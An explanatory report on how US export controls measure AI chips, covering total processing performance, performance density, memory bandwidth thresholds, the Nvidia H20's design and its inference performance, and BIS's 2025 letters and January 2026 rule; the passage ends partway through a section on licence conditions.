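# Memory bandwidth and memory capacity as thresholds in AI chip export controls

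## What do chip export thresholds measure, and where does memory come in?

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a government licence before they ship the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, decides which chips need a licence mainly by putting the manufacturer's advertised performance through a formula and comparing the result with a threshold. The formula counts calculations but not memory, although a chip has to fetch almost everything it calculates with from memory. In some kinds of work, most importantly generating text, the fetching takes longer than the calculating. Regulators and legislators have begun to write memory limits as well, but there is still disagreement about what those limits should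 measure and where they should be set.

### How a number turns into a licence decision

BIS keeps a catalogue of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the code for AI chips is 3A090. A chip needs a licence for certain destinations if it fits the technical description in 3A090. Other rules, such as the government's list of restricted companies, may still block the sale of a chip that falls just short of that description.

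An exporter that needs a licence can still apply for one, and BIS and other agencies judge the application under a policy that BIS has published in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", they have no default answer and look at the facts of each sale. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began these controls, put most applications for China under a presumption of denial. For the few it exempted from that presumption, it listed the level of the technology, the customers and their compliance plans as factors to consider.

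Analysts at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave examples of how this worked under the 2023 version of the rules. An application to sell an H100, then the leading chip from the US designer Nvidia, to a buyer in China would probably fail. An application to sell one to a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent would get case-by-case review. An application to sell one to a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably succeed, because BIS applied a presumption of approval there.

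A threshold can determine either whether a chip needs a licence or how the agencies review the licence application. The thresholds in 3A090 determine whether a chip needs a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets thresholds for how the agencies review applications, including one for memory bandwidth. Exports to China of chips below these thresholds can get case-by-case review.

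### Total processing performance

The central measure is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the definition in full:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do each second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), and running a neural network consists mostly of repeating this operation. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, such as 8 or 16 bits. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs. If it can work with numbers of several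 sizes, the size that gives the highest TPP is used.

Nvidia's H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832, which is 3.3 times the main 3A090 threshold of 4,800. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits, because TPP multiplies the number of operations by their bit length.

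TPP is a theoretical peak. BIS uses the highest value that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, counted for dense matrices (without the speed-up some chips get from skipping zeros). The number is easy to check because nobody has to run a benchmark, but it can differ noticeably from a chip's performance in practice. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C has 80 percent of an H100's TPP, but that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performed about 60 percent as well.

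BIS has also started using TPP to measure whole data centres. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November 2026, exporters need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in another country under a US arms embargo. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. About 758 H200s would reach that total.

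### Performance density and the current thresholds

A buyer can get around a limit on TPP alone by buying several small chips instead of one large one. To prevent this, BIS added a second measure, performance density, in October 2023. It is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind typical of manufacturing processes at 16 nanometres and below.

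*All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, puts the H100's TPP at 15,832 and its performance density at 19.45, which implies about 814 square millimetres of silicon. A chip with one quarter of the H100's performance and area would have a TPP of about 3,958, well below the 4,800 threshold. Its performance density would remain 19.45, so a density test would still cover it.

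BIS set the upper density threshold at 5.92, which Goujon and Kleinhans note is just under the 6.04 of Nvidia's A100, the 2020 chip that the 2022 controls used as their reference point. CSET interprets performance density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. It suggests that officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, but that alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards that they did not mean to control. The density test exempts the older chips. Nvidia's V100 (TPP 2,000, density 2.45) therefore remains uncontrolled, while Google's TPUv4 (TPP 4,400, density 7.81) is controlled.

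The thresholds come in two tiers:

| Paragraph of ECCN 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

A chip needs to meet only one row. The .a tier is for the most powerful chips. In 2023 BIS created a lighter procedure for the .b tier, in which an exporter to China notifies BIS and waits 25 days to learn whether it can sell without a regular licence. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall under these tiers only if their TPP is at least 4,800. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence, but Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes includes none to these thresholds.

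The table has no column for memory. Paragraphs .a and .b contain no test for memory bandwidth, although McGuire lists it next to TPP as one of two parameters on which the controls ban exports to China. A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, does control memory, but only certain fast memory shipped as a component, not the memory already inside a finished AI chip.

### The parts of an AI chip

TPP describes only the processing units, which do the multiply-accumulates. The same die also holds SRAM, a very fast kind of memory that takes up a lot of silicon per bit, so an H100 has room for only tens of megabytes of it. That is enough for the numbers in use at the moment, but not for a large AI model, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can fill tens or hundreds of gigabytes.

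The weights are therefore stored in DRAM, on separate memory chips, and the processor reads them as needed. AI chips use two main kinds of DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked DRAM dies inside the same package as the processor. The short distance allows thousands of parallel connections, which make HBM fast. Graphics double data rate memory (GDDR) sits outside the package, on the circuit board. Gaming cards usually use GDDR, which is cheaper and generally slower than HBM. BIS makes the same distinction in its January 2026 rule, with HBM as its example of "copackaged" DRAM and GDDR as its example of DRAM that is not copackaged.

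The last part is the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips. A model too large for one chip has to run on several, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. On Nvidia's data-centre chips, most of this traffic goes over a link called NVLink.

Memory capacity is how much data the memory holds, in gigabytes, and bandwidth is how fast data moves between the memory and the processor, in gigabytes per second. People often confuse the two, though they are largely independent. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each needs 70 gigabytes. A chip with 48 gigabytes of DRAM can't hold it, however fast that DRAM is. A chip with 80 gigabytes can, and bandwidth then determines how quickly it gets through the weights. One full pass takes about 21 milliseconds at 3,350 gigabytes per second, or 17.5 milliseconds at 4,000. Adding another 80 gigabytes at the same bandwidth would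 not make the pass any faster.

CSET reports that a senior Commerce Department official clarified in November 2023 that SRAM caches on a logic die count toward the die area in the performance density formula, but separate memory stacks such as HBM don't. A designer can therefore add more or faster HBM to a chip without changing its TPP or performance density.

### From the 2022 rule to the H20

The first version of 3A090, in BIS's October 2022 rule, included a limit on a chip's bandwidth to other chips, but expressly excluded volatile memory. The rule covered a chip if it scored 4,800 or more on an early form of TPP and could also move 600 gigabytes per second or more over its inputs and outputs "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories". Volatile memory, of which DRAM is the main example, loses its contents when the power goes off. If the 600-gigabyte threshold had included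 memory traffic, it would hardly have been a limit, since an H100 exchanges more than five times that much data per second with its HBM alone.

Under that rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, so a designer could avoid the requirement by keeping the chip below one of them. Nvidia did this legally with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. According to Goujon and Kleinhans, the A800 had the same TPP as the A100, 4,992.

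BIS responded a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the agency had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A BIS press release from the same month, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), announced that the agency had removed interconnect bandwidth as a parameter. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to restrict a chip, and performance density covered smaller chips. The new rule also clarified the formula, because companies had complained that the 2022 notes allowed more than one way to calculate it. Both the A800 and the H800 were now restricted. Goujon and Kleinhans interpreted this as a message to chip companies not to bother designing high-performance chips for China, since later rules would restrict those too.

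Nvidia bothered anyway. With the interconnect no longer a way out, it had to cut processing performance itself, and the result was the H20. McGuire describes it as a degraded H200, with less than a sixth of the processing power. The figures below are peak values for the server modules, and for the H20 as Nvidia first sold it:

| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989.5 | 989.5 | 148 |
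| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.45 | 19.45 | 2.9 |
| DRAM capacity (all HBM) | 80 GB | 141 GB | 96 GB |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20's design makes sense in light of the thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the 2,400 in paragraph b.1, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 in b.2, so even the lighter tier of controls did not cover it. The density is low because the chip combines a small TPP with a large die. The whole area of a logic die counts, so switching off part of a large die lowers the TPP but not the area, which reduces the density.

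The thresholds gave Nvidia no reason to cut the H20's memory. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but a fifth more DRAM and about a fifth more DRAM bandwidth. Its NVLink is as fast as the H100's, since the limit of 600 gigabytes per second no longer applied.

BIS had aimed its thresholds at training, the work of creating a model. According to the heading over the new parameters in the 2023 rule, their purpose is to ensure that chips "for AI training" are controlled. Training a large model takes enormous amounts of calculation, and an H20 is a poor substitute for an H100 for that work. For running a finished model, however, memory bandwidth often matters more than TPP, as McGuire notes.

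## Why can a chip with low processing performance still generate text quickly?

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, yet it can generate text for a single user about 20 percent faster. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from DRAM again for each token. When the chip serves only a few users, reading the weights takes far longer than the calculations, so the chip with faster memory, here the H20, generates text faster.

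### Prefill and decode

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inference, which means running a finished model, has two phases.

The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, a step called prefill. It loads the weights of the model's first layer, applies them to every token in the prompt, then does the same for each later layer. With a 1,000-token prompt, the chip loads each weight from DRAM once and uses it 1,000 times. Prefill produces the first token of the answer and the KV cache (short for key-value cache), which stores intermediate results for every token so far, so the chip doesn't have to compute them again.

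Decode produces the rest of the answer, one token at a time. The chip runs the newest token through all the layers to get the next one, adds an entry to the KV cache, and repeats. It can't process several tokens of the answer at once, as it did with the prompt, because each token depends on the ones before it. So it has to read all the weights and the KV cache for each token it produces.

Operators can reduce the amount of data the chip reads per token by batching, which means processing several sequences in the same step, typically from different users. The chip produces one token for each sequence, so with 32 sequences (a batch size of 32), one reading of the weights yields 32 tokens. Batching does not reduce the KV cache data read per token, because each sequence has its own cache.

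### The roofline model

Engineers estimate how long a step takes with the roofline model. A chip can fetch the next weights while it is still calculating with the last ones, so the two jobs overlap, and the slower one sets the time:

time per step = the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes read ÷ bandwidth)

Which of the two is larger depends on the work's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. Every chip has a ridge point, which is its peak speed divided by its bandwidth. Bandwidth limits the chip when the work's arithmetic intensity is below the ridge point, and calculating speed limits it when the intensity is above. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, write the same model as a limit on speed, equal to the chip's peak speed or its bandwidth times the arithmetic intensity,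 whichever is smaller. Plotted against arithmetic intensity, this limit rises in a straight line and goes flat at the ridge point, which gives the "roofline" model its name.

A chip's ridge point is the number of operations it must do per byte read from memory to keep its processing units fully busy, so a higher ridge point doesn't mean a better chip. With 8-bit numbers, the H20 can do 296 trillion operations and read 4 trillion bytes per second, which gives a ridge point of 74 operations per byte. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which gives about 591.

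### A worked example

Suppose the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example is dense, meaning that it uses all 70 billion of its one-byte weights for every token. Each token then needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. For simplicity, this calculation leaves out the KV cache.

At a batch size of 1, the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and about 0.5 milliseconds to calculate with them, and it can produce 57 tokens per second. The H100 takes 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights and only 0.07 milliseconds to calculate, so it produces 48 tokens per second and its processing units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. The H100's much higher TPP therefore doesn't help it generate text faster at this batch size.

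Each sequence added to the batch requires another 140 billion operations but, in this simplified case, no extra reading. On the H20, calculating takes as long as reading at a batch size of 37, and larger batches can't raise the chip's total output. The H100 reaches that point at a batch size of about 295.

| Batch size | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second | H20, per user | H100, per user |
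| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 57 | 48 |
| 8 | 457 | 383 | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 2,114 | 1,771 | 57 | 48 |
| 44 | 2,114 | 2,106 | 48 | 48 |
| 128 | 2,114 | 6,126 | 17 | 48 |
| 295 | 2,114 | 14,118 | 7 | 48 |

Bandwidth decides the comparison at small batches and processing performance decides it at large ones. The H100 draws level at a batch size of about 44, and its ceiling is about 6.7 times as high as the H20's, which is simply the ratio of their TPPs. (Whether one chip has room for 295 users' KV caches is a question of memory capacity.)

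The crossover points don't depend much on the details of the example. The explainer *How fast can an LLM go?* also gets 295 tokens, and notes that the threshold depends on the chip but, to a good approximation, not on the model. Sixteen-bit numbers give the same batch sizes as 8-bit ones, because both chips calculate half as fast and the weights take up twice the space.

Prefill follows the same arithmetic, with the length of the prompt in place of the batch size. A 37-token prompt is enough to make the H20 compute-limited. With a 2,000-token prompt, the H20 takes at least 0.95 seconds to produce the first token, and the H100 takes at least 0.14 seconds. A single user with that prompt and a 500-token answer would wait 9.7 seconds on the H20 and 10.6 seconds on the H100. With a 10,000-token prompt and the same answer, the H100 would finish first, in 11.2 seconds compared with 13.5 on the H20.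 On these idealised numbers, the H20 finishes first only if the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer.

### Is the H20 really 20 percent faster?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wrote in 2025 that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 for inference. It took the figure from *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that put the advantage at "over 20%".

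That is almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths, 4,000 to 3,350, or 1.19. In the worked example, the advantage holds at every batch size up to 37, disappears by 44, and then becomes a growing disadvantage. Somala writes in *Ban the H20*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the H20 delivers 20 percent more tokens per second and a 25 percent shorter delay between tokens "at low batch sizes", a condition that IFP leaves out. Bandwidth alone would shorten the delay by about 16 percent, so something else would have to account for the rest.

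The 20 percent figure is about right for decode at small batch sizes, when prompts aren't very long compared with answers, but it doesn't hold for inference in general. The H20 could be several times slower than the H100 for a company that serves short requests from hundreds of users on each chip.

### How close do real chips come to these limits?

The roofline gives an upper limit on speed. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), by Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia, extends it to systems of many chips with a model called LIMINAL. Like the roofline, LIMINAL uses the larger of calculating time and reading time, but it adds a third term for delays that can't overlap with either, mainly the time chips spend waiting for each other's results. The paper applies LIMINAL to the decode phase of three language models: Llama 3 with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V3.

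The baseline is a hypothetical chip with the same memory as the H20 (96 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second) but 7.6 times its processing speed. At small batch sizes, this chip uses 1 percent or less of its capacity for matrix calculations. If its processing speed were cut to the H20's, it would still use less than 10 percent of its reduced capacity.

Davies and colleagues also calculated arithmetic intensities with the KV cache included, which the worked example left out. For the 70-billion-weight Llama with a context of about 1,000 tokens (the prompt and the answer so far), they get 2 operations per byte at a batch size of 1 and 59 at a batch size of 32. The simple calculation gives 2 and 64, so ignoring the cache makes little difference when the context is short. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the figure at a batch size of 32 drops to 20, because the chip spends most of its time reading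 32 separate caches. Long contexts therefore keep a model like this limited by bandwidth at batch sizes where, by the simple calculation, processing speed would limit the H20.

DeepSeek-V3 behaves differently because it compresses its KV cache, so the chip reads fewer bytes and does more calculations with each. At a batch size of 32, its arithmetic intensity rises from about 8 with a short context to 90 with a context of 128,000 tokens, which is above the H20's ridge point of 74 but far below the H100's 591. Patel and Singh state that attention, the part of the model that uses the KV cache, stays bandwidth-limited during decode at any batch size. This fits Llama 3 405B, whose attention approaches 32 operations per byte in the LIMINAL calculations. DeepSeek-V3's attention approaches 512, so it would still be bandwidth-limited on an H100 but not on an H20.

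LIMINAL overestimates speed, as its designers acknowledge. When they timed one large matrix operation on a real H100, it took 736 microseconds, about five times the predicted 146. Compared with a detailed simulation of a commercial chip, its predictions of tokens per second were 1.6 to 2.3 times too high.

*RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) reports a similar gap in measurements at Harvard. Four H100s ran the 70-billion-weight Llama at a batch size of 32, with prompts of 16,000 tokens and answers of 2,000, and reached only 32 percent of their peak memory bandwidth during decode. They drew 90 percent of their rated power in prefill and 34 percent in decode, as you'd expect if most of the processing units were waiting for data during decode. *RPU* attributes the lost bandwidth partly to the overhead of starting many small operations. In separate tests, an H100 came close to its full bandwidth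 only when processing more than about a gigabyte at a time, and the individual matrices in a language model are usually much smaller. Like TPP, the bandwidth on a datasheet is a theoretical peak, so a threshold based on it has the same weakness.

Cutting only a chip's processing performance slows decode, but far less than in proportion. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *SPAD*, simulated such cuts for an H100 running a 176-billion-weight model, with eight chips sharing the work. Removing a fifth of the processing cores slowed decode by only about 2 percent. Halving the chip's processing capacity made decode steps 22 percent slower at a batch size of 64. The plain roofline predicts no slowdown in that case, since an H100 with half its processing capacity would still be bandwidth-limited up to a batch size of about 148.

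Zhang and colleagues then designed a decode chip with high bandwidth and reduced processing capacity. In simulation, it kept 97 percent of the H100's decode performance with a 28 percent lower power rating. They designed it to make inference cheaper, not to comply with export rules, but it makes the same kind of trade-off as the H20. A designer could have good commercial reasons to build such a chip even without a threshold to avoid.

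### Which workloads does a bandwidth threshold reach?

A limit on memory bandwidth mainly affects users who need each answer quickly. According to Adiletta and colleagues, operators who care most about speed have to keep batches small, sometimes to a single sequence. With larger batches, the chip has to read more KV caches at each step, which slows down every user in the batch. Small batches also suit speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together.

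Bandwidth matters even more for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In the worked example, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 175 seconds on an H20 with its original memory. With half the bandwidth they would take 350 seconds, and extra TPP would not shorten the wait. The chip must also read the KV cache, which grows with the text. Patel and Singh calculate that for the 70-billion-weight Llama, at 16 bits, the cache grows from 1.3 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens to 43 gigabytes at 128,000. The weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, so at 128,000 tokens a chip would have to read about 31 percent more per step than the weights alone.

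An operator can get some of the speed back by splitting the model over more chips, since their bandwidths add up, but each added chip helps less. In LIMINAL, 8 baseline chips give a single user of the 70-billion-weight Llama 486 tokens per second, and 128 chips give about 2,100. Using 16 times as many chips gives a little over 4 times the speed because the chips spend more of each step waiting for one another. A bandwidth limit therefore makes fast answers more expensive and, beyond a certain speed, impossible.

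Bandwidth limits have less effect on services with many users and short conversations, because these services can run large batches and have a strong financial reason to do so. Davies and colleagues found that for the smaller Llama model on 128 chips, with a context of 4,000 tokens, giving up around 10 percent of each user's speed produced nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. Once batches are large enough for processing speed to become the limit, a TPP threshold has a large effect, while a bandwidth threshold has little.

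Prefill hardly depends on bandwidth. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, cutting the H100's bandwidth by 40 percent slowed prefill by only 17 percent. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports measurements on a single A100 running four models from the Qwen3 family. With prompts longer than 4,000 tokens, the chip used over 70 percent of its peak computing speed. It used less than 10 percent of its memory bandwidth at around 1,000 tokens and less than 1 percent at 16,000. The same study found that four cards with ordinary GDDR memory, made by the US company Tenstorrent, could compete with the A100 at prefill, and each card cost roughly a tenth as much as the A100. A buyer who could get only chips with slow memory could still use them for prefill.

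Pre-training, the first and largest stage of making a model, resembles prefill. The training text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens each time they read the weights. Training then adds a second pass, also mostly large matrix calculations, in which the chips work out how to adjust the weights. McGuire lists high memory bandwidth as a requirement for training as well as inference, and no training chip could manage with very slow memory. But the prefill results suggest that a moderate cut in bandwidth would slow training much less than decode. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) similarly finds that memory bandwidth is usually the bottleneck for inference, while processing capability typically is for training.

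### Why inference now matters for making models

IFP argues that since the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, inference has been part of developing models as well as using them. Developers now use it to generate synthetic training data and carry out reinforcement learning, so a rule aimed at training has reason to cover inference too. A finished model can also give better answers if it uses more computation on each one. Somala describes a feedback loop in which reasoning models write high-quality training data, developers use the data to improve the underlying model, and the improved model becomes a better reasoning model. Somala also includes AI agents and automated AI research among the uses of inference, although automated research needs training compute as well, to run the experiments that the agents propose.

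The best measurements supporting this argument come from reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model then has to generate new attempts, because the old ones came from its previous weights. Researchers call this generation stage the rollout, and it is ordinary inference.

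Rollouts can take up most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) collects earlier measurements that put the rollout at roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent of each training step. The paper's own tests gave 49 percent, or 58 percent when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. Training commonly waits for every attempt to finish, so the longest attempts determine how long the rollout takes. As shorter attempts finish, the batch shrinks until the chip is working on only a few long sequences, which is when bandwidth matters most.

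In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 at generating rollouts, but that the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient at the training stage that follows. The H20's advantage comes from its lower price. At the paper's rental rates of $1.85 an hour for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800, these results imply that the H20 generated text at about 95 percent of the H800's speed, while the H800 was almost nine times as fast at training.

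*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared six H20s with two H800s of about the same total cost. On mathematics problems with long reasoning and few turns, the H20s needed between 49 and 79 percent of the H800s' time, although each H20 did less work than each H800 because there were three times as many of them. The H800s were faster on a game with many turns, finishing in as little as 53 percent of the H20s' time. The model has to process a growing history at each turn of the game, so prefill is most of the work. In a software engineering task on H800s, generation took only 54 percent of an average 366-second step, and setting up the test environments and updating the model took much of the rest.

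Rollouts for agents that take many short turns can therefore depend more on TPP than on bandwidth, and neither study supports a 20 percent per-chip lead for the H20. But buyers have limited budgets, and they can use both kinds of chip. Yan and colleagues ran rollouts on 24 H20s and training on 24 H800s, and got up to 1.5 times the training throughput of systems with the same budget and only one type of chip. Somala points out that Chinese companies stockpiled H800s before the October 2023 rule stopped their sale. H20s are worth considerably more to a company with such a stockpile than one would expect from their TPP.

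## What memory limits have regulators and legislators written?

US officials and legislators have written two limits on the memory bandwidth of finished AI chips. The stricter one starts at 1,400 gigabytes per second and determines whether a chip needs a licence. BIS imposed it in April 2025 through letters to individual companies, and two bills in Congress would write it into law. The looser one, 6,500 gigabytes per second, is in BIS's January 2026 rule and only affects how the agency reviews applications for chips that already need a licence. None of these texts limits memory capacity.

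### The April 2025 letters

BIS can restrict a product without publishing a rule. It sends a company what exporters call an is-informed letter, which requires a licence for certain goods, usually because the agency sees a risk that buyers will put them to a restricted use. The letter binds only the company that receives it, and the public may never see it.

Nvidia, AMD and Intel each received such a letter in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to ship China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected the letter to cost it up to $5.5 billion, mainly in inventory and purchase commitments. AMD reported a similar requirement for the MI308, its own chip for the Chinese market.

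Neither company gave the limits as numbers. Those came from Intel, which reportedly told its Chinese customers that it needed a licence for any chip with at least one of the following:

- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
- input-output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
- a sum of the two of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more

The H20's DRAM bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the first limit, so it needed a licence on that ground alone. Its NVLink bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second is below the second limit.

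The limit on the sum prevents a designer from approaching both of the other limits at once. A chip with 1,300 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth and 1,000 of input-output bandwidth is below each separate limit, but it needs a licence because the sum is 2,300. A chip with 1,399 of DRAM bandwidth can have only about 300 of input-output bandwidth, and one with 1,099 of input-output bandwidth can have only about 600 of DRAM bandwidth.

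The three letters may have set different limits, since Nvidia described its own by reference to the H20. But Nvidia later designed another chip for China with a reported DRAM bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, an odd choice if its limit were much higher.

This test does not use TPP, so the H20's low TPP no longer kept it outside the controls. The letters are probably why McGuire lists memory bandwidth among the parameters the United States uses to ban exports to China, although 3A090 has no memory bandwidth test.

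The H20 restriction lasted about three months in practice. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the chip, and the government later asked for 15 percent of the revenue in return. Nvidia still had to apply for the licences, so the administration could stop the sales again without writing a new rule. MacKenzie's statement that the administration had "rescinded" the controls on H20s, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, an article for an advocacy group, is therefore not strictly accurate.

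### The January 2026 rule

BIS had controlled HBM sold as a separate component since December 2024, but it first published a limit on the memory bandwidth of finished AI chips on 15 January 2026. The rule took effect the same day. BIS did not ask for public comments beforehand, because export control law exempts it from doing so.

On balance, the rule loosened the controls. BIS previously reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

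BIS doesn't explain how it chose the two limits, but it gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD advertises the MI325X with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so the TPP limit is less than half a percent above that chip's figure and the bandwidth limit is about 8 percent above. BIS seems to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits so that they would qualify.

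Unlike the 1,400 figure in the letters, the 6,500 figure applies only to chips that fit the description in 3A090, which depends on TPP and performance density. If a chip doesn't fit, the January rule's limits don't apply, however fast its memory is. The table shows how this works for two real chips and for two hypothetical versions of them with faster memory.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence needed under 3A090? | Review of exports to China |
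| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | Not applicable |
| H20 with doubled bandwidth (hypothetical) | 2,368 | 8,000 | No | Not applicable |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Case by case |
| H200 with faster memory (hypothetical) | 15,832 | 7,000 | Yes | Presumption of denial |

Doubling the H20's bandwidth would take it well past 6,500 gigabytes per second but would not change its status under the published rules. Nvidia would need a licence for either version only because of the letter it received. The H200 already needs a licence because of its TPP, but if its bandwidth rose past 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS would probably refuse the licence instead of reviewing the sale case by case.

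The lenient review also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS keeps the presumption of denial when a dealer in another country re-exports an H200 to China, or when an exporter sells one to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad.

### What counts as DRAM bandwidth

BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth as the aggregate bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, between the chip and its DRAM. HBM inside the package and GDDR on the circuit board both count, so replacing one with the other at the same bandwidth doesn't lower the figure. SRAM on the processor die doesn't count, because it isn't DRAM.

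An AI chip can read DRAM attached to a neighbouring central processing unit (CPU) over the same link that the two chips use for all their other traffic. An exporter could count the DRAM traffic as DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, both or neither. BIS addresses this in two notes to its definition of total DRAM bandwidth. Note 1.a excludes remotely accessed DRAM from the total if the exporter has already included that traffic in the chip's interconnect bandwidth. Note 1.b requires the exporter to include all other traffic between the chip and DRAM, wherever the DRAM is and however the chip reaches it.

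Suppose a chip reads its own HBM at 6,000 gigabytes per second and can exchange another 900 with a CPU's DRAM over an external link. The 900 counts as interconnect bandwidth, so under note 1.a the chip's total DRAM bandwidth is 6,000, which is below the limit. If the extra DRAM instead sits behind a helper chip in the same package, the 900 doesn't count as interconnect bandwidth, because BIS's definition excludes connections to other chips in the package. Note 1.b then adds it to the DRAM total, which becomes 6,900, and the chip no longer qualifies for lenient review.

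Together, the two notes ensure that the exporter counts each path to DRAM once. But the January rule limits only memory bandwidth, so under note 1.a a designer can move memory traffic onto the interconnect, where it sets no maximum. The test in the April 2025 letters is less open to this because it also limits interconnect bandwidth and the sum of the two, which is the same whichever one the traffic counts toward.

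BIS defines interconnect bandwidth as the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" over all the chip's inputs and outputs, so it counts data going both in and out. Nvidia's figure of 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink likewise combines 450 in each direction. A chip's connection to its HBM normally carries data in one direction at a time, so nearly all of a DRAM bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is available for reading. Adding the two bandwidths together therefore gives 900 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth the same weight as 900 of DRAM bandwidth, although the interconnect can bring data to the processor only half as fast.

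### Conditions and laboratory tests

An exporter who wants the lenient review must give BIS five specifications: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, co-packaged DRAM capacity and the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP. Only the first two have limits. The exporter must also explain any changes to the chip's specifications since launch, so BIS would find out if a company began shipping an old chip with faster memory.

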